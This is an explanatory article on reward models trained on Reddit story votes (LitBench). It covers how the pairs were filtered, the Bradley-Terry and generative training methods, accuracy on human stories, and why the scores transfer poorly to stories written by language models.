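# Reward models trained on votes for human stories, applied to stories written by language models

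## How a reward model is trained on votes for human stories

A reward model scores a text, or picks the better of two, as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers of language models need stand-ins because human readers are too slow and expensive to evaluate the thousands of drafts a developer may want judged in an afternoon. Reward models are mainly used in training. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a reward model to human preferences, then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. Mechanical checks can often replace human opinion in mathematics and programming, but fiction has no single correct answer to check against, since one prompt can lead to any number of good stories. A reward model for fiction therefore has to be trained on readers' judgments.

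Collecting new opinions from readers is expensive, so some researchers use existing votes on stories that amateurs posted to an internet forum. A vote-trained reward model is one whose training labels come from such votes. It is trained on human stories, which people wrote, and developers then use it on machine stories, which language models wrote. How well that can work depends first on what the votes were and how the model learned from them.

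### Pairs, judges and a forum

Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences. Each record contains two texts that answer the same request and a label showing which one people preferred. Comparing texts avoids a problem with marks out of ten, where two readers who like a text equally may give it different marks.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of reward model. A scalar reward model gives each text a number. A generative reward model is a language model that takes in two texts and writes which is better, often after a critique. A developer without a trained reward model can ask a general language model to compare two stories. The verdict of such an off-the-shelf judge depends on its general training and the wording of the request.

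The votes come mostly from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with short stories. The preprint of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reported that the forum had 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories. Readers can upvote or downvote each reply, and its score is 1 plus the upvotes minus the downvotes, according to the Hugging Face description of Stanford Human Preferences, an older Reddit dataset. The votes also move replies up and down the page, as a Penguin Random House guide for authors explains, so a story that scores well early gets more readers and more chances for upvotes.

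### From votes to labels

A raw vote count is thus a poor measure of quality, and most of the work in *LitBench* went into choosing which counts to compare. In the published version, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a training set and a separate test set by the same rules. They took the training stories from a public collection of r/WritingPrompts posts and found the test stories through their own searches on Reddit.

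Each story must have at least 10 upvotes, because a difference between two votes and four could be chance. It must also have at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Two stories then form a pair only if their vote counts differ by at least 25%. Fein and colleagues measured the difference as a percentage of the winner's count, which is why no winner in the data has fewer than 14 upvotes. Against a loser with 10 upvotes, a lead of 3 is only 23% of the winner's 13, but a lead of 4 is 29% of the winner's 14.

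The winner must also have been posted later than the loser. This rule comes from Stanford Human Preferences, and Stevens (2023) explains it in *Predicting Helpful Responses*: a later reply has had less visibility, so if it still gets more support, readers probably did prefer it. Suppose one story was posted at noon and has 40 upvotes, and another was posted at six in the evening and has 60. The pair is kept because the later story has more upvotes. If the counts were reversed, the noon story might be better or might only have had six more hours of readers, so Fein and colleagues drop the pair. The rule discards many pairs in which the earlier story really was better, but a forum with a million stories still provides enough pairs without them. The training records on Hugging Face include both stories' posting times, so anyone can check how the rule was applied.

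The longer story won in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so a model could have been right about two times in three just by picking the longer story. To remove this bias, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 bins by the difference in length and deleted pairs until the distribution was symmetrical. The winner is now longer by a given amount about as often as it is shorter by that amount, so picking the longer story does no better than chance.

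What remained was 43,827 training pairs, made from 50,309 different stories, and 2,480 test pairs from 3,543 stories. The test stories average 550 words.

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or some wordplay, while the losers tended to feel dry or hard to follow. Bad grammar seldom decided which story won. One prompt was to write a story with a twist ending in fifty words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer fills a hall with her voice and bows to applause, then turns out to be washing her hair. In the losing story, Satan wins his last fight with God.

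Fein and colleagues also studied the same question statistically. They used a small network called a sparse autoencoder to break down the difference between the stories in each pair into 32 features that a language model could name. A linear model using those features picked the winner in 61.2% of held-out pairs. Inner reflection by the protagonist, storytelling about storytelling and witty dialogue all counted in a story's favour. The feature with the largest weight, first-person narration that stays fixed on the narrator, counted against a story. Fein and colleagues read these features as evidence that the labels capture writing quality and not just popularity. The features do concern the writing, but the dislike of first-person narrators looks more like the taste of one forum than a general rule of literature. Votes on that forum also depend on humour, the hour of posting and the author's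 reputation. Fein and colleagues note in the preprint that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The labels say only which story won. To get from there to a score for a single story, Fein and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first text is preferred. If story A has score $r_A$ and story B has score $r_B$, then

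$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1.27 gives $1/(1 + e^{-1.27}) = 1/1.281$, or 78%.

The scores themselves come from an ordinary language model with a small change. Fein and colleagues added one linear layer to the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model would normally predict the next token, so that the output is a single number. They then trained all the weights to make the following loss small:

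$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

For the earlier pair with the gap of 1.27, the loss is $-\log 0.78$, about 0.25, if the story with the higher score won the vote, and $-\log 0.22$, about 1.52, if the other story won. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome, which is 0.22 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore hardly change it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model in this way took up to a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

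The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two stories in a pair. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Because both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss doesn't determine how the score of a ghost story should compare with that of a joke written for another prompt. The loss also ignores the margin of victory, so a win by 14 votes to 10 gets the same label as a win by 5,000 to 10.

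### Generative reward models

The generative version needs no new layer. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) print a full training example in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the 43,827 LitBench pairs. Each example opens with the question of which of two stories written for the same Reddit prompt would get more upvotes. It then lists what Reddit users are supposed to like, such as original ideas, good pacing and clever twists, and gives the stories, labelled A and B. The correct continuation names the winner, and the loss applies only to the token for the letter "A" or "B". Training took one pass over the data on a single consumer graphics card.

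The template omits the stories' writing prompt, so a reward model trained with it can learn what a popular story looks like but cannot directly assess whether a story follows its prompt.

The mathematics is similar to Bradley-Terry. A language model computes a number for each possible next token, and if $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the numbers for the two letters, the probability of "A" rather than "B" is $\sigma(z_A - z_B)$. But the model computes both numbers from a text containing both stories, so neither number is a score for a single story. Ranking ten stories therefore takes many comparisons, where a Bradley-Terry model would need ten scores. The order of the stories can also change the result. Fein and colleagues shuffled winners and losers between the two positions, and Ling and colleagues run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

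Fein and colleagues trained another variant that writes out its reasoning before it outputs a letter. The reasoning in its training examples came from GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model.

### Accuracy on human stories

The test is the share of the 2,480 held-out pairs in which a model picks the story that won the vote. Guessing gives 50%. Fein and colleagues report these results, with the off-the-shelf judges tried in both orders and asked for an explanation before the verdict:

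| Model | How it was used | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Bradley-Terry, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Generative, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative model with written reasoning | Trained on LitBench | 72% (up to 74% at larger sizes) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off-the-shelf judge | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Off-the-shelf judge | 71.0% |
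| GPT-4.1 | Off-the-shelf judge | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Off-the-shelf judge | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Off-the-shelf judge | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off-the-shelf judge | 58.1% |

The 78% here is a proportion of all the pairs, regardless of how far apart the scores in each pair were. It is unrelated to the 78% in the worked example, which was the predicted probability for one pair.

A Llama model of 8 billion parameters gets 58% of the pairs right as an off-the-shelf judge and 78% after training on the votes, five points more than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 2,480 pairs, chance alone would move a result by about 1.6 points either way, and somewhat more in practice, since many stories appear in more than one pair. The lead over Claude is therefore probably real, but the task was to predict Reddit votes, and the trained models had seen 43,827 examples of these while the off-the-shelf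 judges had seen none.

Written reasoning made the generative model worse. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of taste. Alternatively, the model may have learned mistakes from GPT-4.1, which wrote the reasoning it was trained to imitate and was itself right in only 70% of pairs. The results don't show which explanation is right. Reasoning hurt larger models less. The larger models with reasoning reached 74%, while the generative model without it did about as well at 1.5 billion parameters as at 7 billion.

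To test the pairing rules, Fein and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models on looser versions of the data. Without the rule that the winner must be the later story, accuracy levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 pairs. With that rule but without balanced lengths, 1.03 million pairs gave 70% accuracy, and the model mostly scored the longer story higher. The smaller training set that followed all the rules gave better accuracy. But the test pairs follow the same rules, which puts models trained on looser data at a disadvantage, so part of the gain may come from that match rather than from better labels.

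The judges in the table date from early 2025 or before, several generations of models ago. The newest scores on this test, from October 2026, are for small and mid-sized open models. Li and colleagues measured 62.8% for Qwen3-4B and 67.0% for Gemma 3 12B without further training, and between 57% and 70% for six public reward models built for general use. Their own training method, using a broad mixture of data that included LitBench pairs, raised Qwen and Gemma to 65.7% and 69.6%. None of these models reaches the 78% of the specialised models. No score seems to have been published for a leading general model of 2026, so current off-the-shelf judges may score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73%.

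Scores from different studies are also not strictly comparable, because the test sets may differ. Fein and colleagues released theirs as comment identifiers, so other researchers must fetch the stories from Reddit, and Hugging Face's *LitBench-Test* lists 2,381 pairs instead of 2,480. The effect is probably small. Gemma 3 12B scored 65.7% in the original study and 67.0% in the one from October 2026, and a different prompt could explain a difference of that size.

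All of these figures concern predicting votes on a forum where people post stories for other people. The training stories were all posted before 2023, most of them between 2014 and 2022, and none of the 43,827 pairs was put together to compare stories written by language models. The test stories date from after 2 January 2023, when language models had come into wide use, so a few of them may be machine-written without saying so. Fein and colleagues also asked readers about machine-written stories that their finished model had ranked, but those stories were not used to train it.

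## What changes when the stories come from a language model

The 78% accuracy on LitBench is an average over pairs of human stories from one forum. A developer who uses the same reward model to choose among a language model's drafts is applying it to texts unlike those it learned from, a difference researchers call distribution shift. This shift can lower accuracy even if readers' tastes stay the same, because the reward model learned only the tastes that affected votes on human stories.

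*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures the size of a stylistic shift relative to how much human texts vary. It divides the average gap between machine and human text by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human writing. In fiction, three changes matter for a reward model. Machine stories are more reliably fluent than forum stories, differ less from one another, and have stylistic features that are rare in human stories.

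### A higher floor of fluency

Some stories on a forum lose readers because they are confusing. Fein and colleagues found that losing stories in LitBench included some with odd word choices or too many characters for a short piece. Language models seldom have these problems in short stories. *Style over Story* (2025) summarizes earlier studies that found machine stories fluent from sentence to sentence and able to compete with human ones on structure and readability, but lacking in originality.

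Measurements of perplexity are consistent with this. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts a text's next words badly. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), human narratives had substantially higher perplexity than machine narratives written to the same prompts, whichever model measured it. Perplexity is only an indirect sign of fluency, since a predictable text is seldom garbled but may well be dull.

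The fluency comes largely from post-training, in which developers train a model on instructions and preferences after it has learned to predict raw text. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) left out the version of the open model OLMo 3 7B without post-training because it didn't write coherent stories and kept breaking the word limit.

When the weakest stories are better, a reward model gets fewer easy pairs. Suppose that in a third of the human pairs one story is plainly hard to follow, and that the reward model gets 95% of those pairs right. It then needs 69.5% on the rest to reach 78% overall. Without those easy pairs, its accuracy would fall to about 70%, although the model itself hasn't changed. These figures are invented, and the real effect may be smaller, since LitBench's minimum of 10 upvotes should already keep out some of the weakest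 stories.

Polished writing can also sway human readers. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of about five sentences around three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The machine stories used more complex language but scored lower on automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity. Two trained raters with creative writing experience broadly agreed with those measures. Lay raters and three language models acting as judges rated the machine stories as more creative, and their ratings tended to rise with linguistic complexity, including word count.

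Votes on Reddit come mostly from lay readers, so a reward model trained on them could learn the same bias toward polished writing. Fein and colleagues removed the part of this bias that comes from length by balancing the lengths of winning and losing stories.

### Less variety

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Kafka story, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 16 there is a bakery to look out for. Each continuation is a reasonable piece of writing, and only someone who reads several would notice the repetition.

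To measure this, Xu and colleagues cut stories into short segments. For each segment, they had a language model continue the story 20 times from every earlier point, and asked GPT-4 whether the segment's plot turned up in those continuations. A segment's score is an average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the share of continuations that contain its plot, with more weight on continuations that started earlier. A plot turn scores 0.7 if it appears in half the continuations and 3.0 if it appears in a twentieth of them.

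Human stories scored on average more than 6 points higher than stories by LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta. Most of the repetition is common to LLaMA-3 and GPT-4, and not just the result of a model repeating its own ideas. When GPT-4 supplied the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the scores on r/WritingPrompts prompts rose by only 1.6 points.

Models newer than GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 show the same pattern. Thennal and Hatzel compared stories from ten of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with human stories from r/WritingPrompts that had at least 100 upvotes. Each comparison used three stories written for the same prompt, a reference and two candidates. An automatic method, which agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, judged which candidate's plot was closer to the reference's. When the reference and one candidate came from the same large model, that candidate was closer in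 80% to 90% of cases for most models and in 73.9% for Kimi K2.5. When the reference and one candidate were both written by humans, the human candidate was closer in only 30.8% of cases.

The low human figure means that a machine story usually resembles a given human story more than another human story does. Thennal and Hatzel infer that models converge on an average narrative, which would be closer to most human stories than those stories are to one another. Telling the models to write something as different as possible from all the earlier stories didn't change the overall pattern. Raising the temperature setting, which makes word choice more random, had little effect on preference-trained models.

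Post-training also narrows the range of style. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had successive versions of OLMo 32B continue human stories from *The New Yorker*. Before post-training, the continuations varied about six times as much in style from story to story as the human originals, but by the end they varied only about half as much as the originals. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) likewise reports that machine continuations vary less and are more predictable than human ones.

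The gap is probably smaller against forum fiction than against a literary magazine. In *The New Yorker*, 41% of sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, and the final model brought that down by about 21 percentage points. On StoryStar, where anyone can publish, the drop was about 6 points from a human level of 23%. Amateur fiction was already closer to the model's usual manner, and as Li, Zhu and colleagues point out, the smaller drop doesn't mean the model writes it better.

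### How a narrow spread lowers accuracy

Similar stories need not be equally good, but if they share a plot and a voice, readers have less to choose between. To see how that could affect a reward model, suppose each story's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of quality divided by the standard deviation of error. The reward model ranks two stories wrongly only if the difference in their errors has the opposite sign to the difference in their quality and is larger in size.

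Now plot each pair as a point, with its quality difference on the horizontal axis and its error difference on the vertical axis, each divided by its own spread. Every direction from the centre is then equally likely. Among the pairs in which the first story is better, the ranking is right for all directions from $-\arctan(s)$ up to $\pi/2$, out of a half-circle of $\pi$. Hence

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(s)}{\pi}.$$

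An $s$ of 1.21 gives 78% accuracy. If the spread in story quality halves and the errors stay the same size, $s$ falls to 0.605 and accuracy to 67%. At a quarter of the original spread, accuracy is 59%, not far above guessing. The reward model scores each story as accurately as before, but the differences it has to detect are now small compared with its errors.

This is an illustration, not a measurement. The value 1.21 is the one that yields 78%, and the quarter is arbitrary. LitBench's pairs are also not random, since Fein and colleagues kept only those with a clear difference in votes.

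The weakest assumption is that the reward model's errors stay the same size. Some errors come from features that it weights wrongly. If machine stories also vary less in those features, the errors shrink along with the differences in quality, and accuracy may not fall. Errors could also grow if machine stories vary in ways that the votes didn't cover.

### Features that votes may not cover

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared 61,608 human and machine stories. They took 10,272 human stories from published books, derived a writing prompt from each and had five recent models write to the same prompts. A language model then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often the plot jumps in time. Using only the answers about narrative choices, not prose style, a classifier separated human from machine stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. (F1 measures accuracy,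 counting both missed cases and false alarms.) Rewriting clichés and purple prose in a sample of machine stories lowered the score only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

Characters' emotions appeared mainly as bodily sensations and metaphors, such as a tightening chest, in 81% of the machine stories and 38% of the human ones. The narrator commented on the story's themes in 77% of machine stories and 52% of human ones. Machine stories more often had no subplots, and they named real books and authors about half as often as human stories did. The human stories varied more, lying about a fifth farther from their average than the machine stories did from theirs.

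These percentages come from published stories of several thousand words, so they may not hold for 550-word Reddit replies. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between 200 stories from another Reddit forum, r/shortstories, and 4,400 stories from eight older and mostly small models. Protagonists in the models' stories were more often stereotyped and more often changed during the story. Most of them also reached a definite resolution, while most protagonists in the human-written stories didn't. These findings rely on a classifier that makes mistakes, and even the experts who labelled its test stories agreed only moderately.

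Most of these are differences in frequency. Plenty of human stories describe fear as a tightening chest, so votes on them give a reward model some evidence of how readers respond to that device. Other features hardly occur in human fiction, so the votes give little or no evidence about them. For example, Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that 88.3% of 20,000 machine stories contained words from a list of 11 that are uncommon in published literature.

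### Why votes cannot settle the score of an unseen feature

The Bradley-Terry loss shows why. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reward model scores a story by adding up weighted features:

$$r(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the amount of feature $k$ in story $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight that training has to find. For a training pair, let $d_k$ be the amount of the feature in the winner minus the amount in the loser. The gap between the two scores is the sum of all the $w_k d_k$. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual winner, the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is

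$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = -(1 - p)\, d_k.$$

Training moves each weight a small step down this slope, so a pair changes $w_k$ in proportion to $d_k$. If the model gave the winner a 78% chance of winning and only the winner has the feature, then $d_k$ is 1 and the weight rises by 0.22 times the step size. If both stories have the feature, or neither does, $d_k$ is 0 and the weight doesn't change. A feature that never differs within a training pair therefore keeps its initial weight, which in a reward model built from a language model comes from pretraining. Adding more human pairs doesn't change the weight if $d_k$ is 0 in those as well.

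Accuracy on human stories can't reveal the problem either. Suppose two reward models are identical except for their weight on a feature that no human story contains, which is 0 in the first model and 2 in the second. They give every human story the same score, so both get 78% on LitBench. But if two machine stories differ only in that feature, the first model gives each a 50% chance of winning, while the second gives the story with the feature an 88% chance. Votes on human stories can't show which model is right.

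A reward model can learn only a little more about a rare feature than about one that never appears in human stories. If a feature occurs in one human story in 10,000, about nine of LitBench's 43,827 training pairs will have it on one side only. Nine votes are weak evidence of whether readers like the feature, because even if they didn't care about it, the votes would split six to three or more unevenly about half the time.

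Real reward models are more complicated than a weighted sum. Fine-tuning changes all the weights of the underlying language model, and a phrase that never appears in the human stories shares much of its internal representation with phrases that do. Training can therefore change the score of an unseen feature, but only through its resemblance to features that do appear in them. If the model represents a stock machine phrase much as it represents vivid human prose, it will score the phrase like vivid prose, even though no reader has voted on it. That score may match readers' opinions, but only their judgments of machine stories can show whether it does.

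Unseen features also affect the ranking only when they differ between the stories being compared. If all of a generator's drafts contain the same odd name, the name adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking doesn't change.

### What won votes, and what language models write anyway

The features that did differ among the forum stories are easier to study. The table shows the ten that Fein and colleagues list from their sparse autoencoder analysis, with each feature's weight in the linear model and, in the last column, the share of pairs in which it was active. A positive weight means that the story with more of the feature tended to win. About four of the 32 features are active for a typical pair.

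| Feature | Weight | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's detailed inner thoughts and self-reflection | +0.178 | 27.0% |
| Self-referential storytelling, such as breaking the fourth wall | +0.157 | 10.9% |
| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour | +0.139 | 12.1% |
| Warm portrayal of close family | +0.107 | 26.4% |
| Reflection on how a strange or reality-altering event affects someone | +0.086 | 9.4% |
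| First-person narration that stays on the narrator | −0.288 | 27.4% |
| Long passages of world-building | −0.084 | 10.7% |
| Exposition through dialogue, with little narrative around it | −0.074 | 11.3% |
| Sudden turn from despair to hope | −0.073 | 5.1% |
| Vivid sensory description of pain, illness or death | −0.054 | 4.3% |

The linear model's 61.2% accuracy is 11 points better than guessing, while the full reward models are 28 points better, so the table is missing much of what a trained reward model uses. The listed features are still useful for asking which qualities of winning stories a language model can easily produce without writing a better story.

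Stories by language models usually show their characters' inner reflection. Russell and colleagues rated how deeply each story enters its characters' minds on a scale from 1 to 5, and machine stories averaged 3.93, compared with 3.67 for human ones. Brei and colleagues found that the great majority of protagonists had a clearly visible inner life in both the Reddit stories and their machine counterparts. If nearly every machine draft has this feature, it is of little use for telling good drafts from bad ones.

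The largest weight in the table is just as easy to satisfy, since a generator can avoid first-person narration by changing the pronoun. But that weight needs careful interpretation. First-person stories tend to be full of the narrator's thoughts, so first-person narration and inner reflection often occur together, while a linear model estimates each weight with the other feature held fixed. A confessional first-person story gets +0.178 for inner reflection and −0.288 for first-person narration, a total of −0.110 if both features are equally active. The same confession in the third person would get only the +0.178. Forum readers might not prefer the third-person version by that much, but a language model can easily write it.

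Machine stories are less self-referential than human ones. Russell and colleagues measured an average of 0.39 for machine stories and 0.67 for human ones, on a scale where 0 means the story never breaks the fourth wall. Machine narrators also addressed the reader less often. A prompt or further training could probably change that, because a narrator can address the reader without any change to the plot.

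Wit seems rarer in the machine stories. Dialogue made up a smaller share of them, and it served philosophical debate in 59% of them, compared with 34% of the human stories. Neither measure is a count of jokes, but philosophical debate doesn't obviously lead to them.

Some of the negative weights could help a developer. Brei and colleagues suggest that protagonists in machine stories change so often because their mood shifts noticeably, for example from sad at the start to joyful at the end. Xu and colleagues found that an unusual plot turn in machine stories was more often followed immediately by a predictable one, which they attribute to hurried endings. Forum voters disliked a sudden turn from despair to hope in human stories, so a reward model trained on their votes might give such endings a lower score. But the evidence for that weight is thin, because the feature was active in only about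 one pair in twenty.

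## How well the scores rank machine stories

Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on machine stories twice. They concluded from a small study with crowd workers that it generalizes to stories by language models. An appendix to the 2026 version of *LitBench* gives the model's accuracy on five sets of comparisons compiled by other researchers, and those results are much less encouraging.

### Top story against bottom story

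Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, write stories for 40 LitBench prompts. They scored the stories with their Llama-based Bradley-Terry model, which gets 78% on LitBench. For each prompt, crowd workers then compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The 46 workers came from the US and the UK through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and earned $12 an hour. Between 10 and 13 of them judged each pair, for a total of 400 to 520 judgments, or about ten per worker.

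The workers chose the top story 56.4% of the time and the bottom story 43.6%. In the 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues reported 57% and 41%, which leaves 2% unaccounted for. Dropping the missing judgments or splitting them evenly gives about 58%, so neither explains the later figure of 56.4%. The versions otherwise describe the study the same way, and the difference is too small to matter much.

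The number of stories matters more, but it is unclear. Both versions say that the models wrote "64 stories each seeded from 40 LitBench prompts", which could mean 64 stories per prompt (2,560 in total) or 64 per model (128 in total, about three per prompt). It can't mean 64 stories in total, because 40 prompts with a top and a bottom story each require at least 80.

### How good is 56.4%?

The study's lower figure is not directly comparable to the 78% on LitBench. On LitBench the model has to match the combined votes of many readers, while the study counts each worker's choice separately. If every worker independently had a 56.4% chance of choosing the top story, a majority of 11 workers would choose it in 67% of pairs.

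Differences in taste also put a ceiling on the result. Suppose that in every pair a share $p$ of readers prefers the more popular story. No reward model can then match more than a share $p$ of the individual choices. Two random readers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The usual measure of agreement, $\kappa$ (kappa), rescales this so that 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means complete agreement. With two equally likely answers, $\kappa = (2p-1)^2$, and so

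$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

Fein and colleagues don't report how well their workers agreed. The nearest estimate comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which people compared excerpts of up to 450 words by human writers and language models. On writing quality, $\kappa$ was 0.08 among 516 college-educated readers, who also came from Prolific, and 0.41 among 28 readers with training from graduate writing programmes. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports values between 0.07 and 0.22 for lay readers. The ceiling is 64% for a $\kappa$ of 0.08, 73% for 0.22 and 82% for 0.41. The true ceiling is somewhat lower if some pairs divide readers more evenly than others.

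The 56.4% figure is almost halfway from chance to the best possible result if the workers agreed as little as other Prolific readers, but it is poor if they agreed as much as trained readers.

Agreement among readers also affects how certain the 56.4% figure is. If the 460 judgments were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points. But they are clustered by prompt, with 10 to 13 judgments of the same two stories. Clustering multiplies the variance by about $1 + (m-1)\kappa$, where $m$ is the number of judgments per pair and $\kappa$ measures agreement. With $m = 11.5$ and $\kappa = 0.08$, the standard error rises to 3.1 points, and 56.4% is two standard errors above chance. With $\kappa = 0.41$, it rises to 5.3 points, and the result could easily be luck. The result is therefore most convincing if readers mostly disagreed with one another, but in that case no score could predict their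 choices well.

The study also used the pairs that should be easiest for the model. It set the highest score against the lowest, while two ordinary drafts usually have scores much closer together. To get a rough idea of the difference, suppose that a reader's opinion of a story is $s$ times its score plus everything that the score misses, with both parts normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the top and bottom scores are $g$ standard deviations apart, a reader chooses the top story with probability

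$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s\,g}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among 64 stories, $g$ averages about 4.7, so an $s$ of only 0.05 is enough to produce 56.4%. For two stories picked at random, accuracy is again $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arctan(s)/\pi$, which comes to 51.5%. With about three stories per prompt, $g$ is about 1.8, $s$ is 0.13 and accuracy on random pairs is 54%.

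These illustrations assume that readers' liking rises steadily with the score. If liking levels off among the highest scores, the model would do better on ordinary pairs than the calculation suggests. Still, under either reading of "64 stories each", the study is compatible with a score that barely predicts which of two ordinary drafts a reader will prefer.

Fein and colleagues seem to have ranked the stories of both generators together, so in some pairs GPT-4.1 may have written the top story and GPT-4o the bottom one. Workers who chose the top story in those pairs may have been responding to a general difference between the two generators. A developer who wants to pick the best of one generator's drafts needs to make finer distinctions.

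Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge on LitBench, also performed at chance, according to the preprint. If it judged the same pairs, the comparison favours the reward model, because those pairs were the ones the reward model had scored furthest apart. Claude might have done better on the stories it rated best and worst itself. The reward model's lead of six or seven points is also not much more than the uncertainty in either result, because there were only 40 prompts. Still, Claude's failure makes it more plausible that the readers' choices in these pairs were hard for anyone to predict.

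In the preprint, Fein and colleagues write that training on Reddit labels "generalizes to fresh creative-writing prompts", but add that the 40% disagreement leaves a lot of room for improvement. In the 2026 version, they treat generalization to new machine stories as confirmed and suggest using the models to guide future writing systems. The stories in the study were new, but the prompts came from LitBench. The evidence supports the weaker claim that ordinary readers probably like the highest-scoring machine stories slightly better than the lowest-scoring ones when the prompts resemble those on Reddit.

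### Five sets that other researchers had assembled

The appendix test uses the Writing Quality Benchmark from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), which draws on five sources. Each item has a writing instruction, two responses and a label for the better one. The sources differ widely in who wrote the texts and who judged them.

Style-Mimic contains only human writing. Each of its 150 examples pairs a paragraph by an award-winning author, such as Haruki Murakami or Zadie Smith, with an imitation by a student from a graduate writing programme. Synthetic-Mirror pairs human with machine writing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a paragraph from summaries of 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* flash fiction, one per summary, which gives 560 pairs. The benchmark's overview lists experts as the annotators of both sets, but nobody compared the two paragraphs in each pair,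 and the labels rest on the assumption that the award-winning author's text is better.

Experts judged the 48 stories in Art-or-Artifice. Twelve are from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote one story from the plot of each of those 12. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes the judges as creative writing professors, literary agents and authors with graduate training.

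LAMP-Test has 201 groups of three short texts. Each group contains a language model's draft and two versions of it edited by a language model or a person. Three professional writers ranked the texts in each group.

LM Arena is a public website where visitors enter a request, see responses from two language models and vote for one. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used GPT-4o to remove responses that weren't creative writing, which left 1,959 comparisons.

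The next table gives the results of Fein and colleagues' best model, presumably the same Llama model as in the study. The last column gives the highest accuracy that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu report for any other model or, for LM Arena, the highest that Li and colleagues report.

| Set | Writers | Who decided the winner | Pairs correct | Standard error | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
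| Style-Mimic | Authors and students | Nobody; the author wins by assumption | 66.78% (201 of 301) | 3.8 | 68.7% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | Authors and language models | Nobody; the author wins by assumption | 50.18% (563 of 1,122) | 2.1 | 100% |
| Art-or-Artifice | Authors and language models | Three experts | 47.22% (68 of 144) | 5.9 | 85.4% |
| LAMP-Test | Language models, with some human editing | Three professional writers | 47.77% (578 of 1,210) | 2.0 | 76.1% |
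| LM Arena | Language models | Website visitors | 53.75% (1,053 of 1,959) | 1.1 | 65.2% |

The standard errors are $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, converted to percentage points, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of separate pairs. Except in LM Arena, the benchmark lists every pair twice, in opposite orders. A Bradley-Terry model scores each text alone, so the second listing repeats the first result, and $n$ is about half the printed total. For Style-Mimic this gives $\sqrt{0.668 \times 0.332 / 150} = 0.038$, or 3.8 percentage points. These errors are still too small for sets in which the same text appears in several pairs, because those pairs are not independent. The 72 separate pairs in Art-or-Artifice, for example, come from 12 plots.

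The model is clearly above chance on Style-Mimic, by more than four standard errors, and slightly above chance on LM Arena, by about three. Its results on the other sets are consistent with chance.

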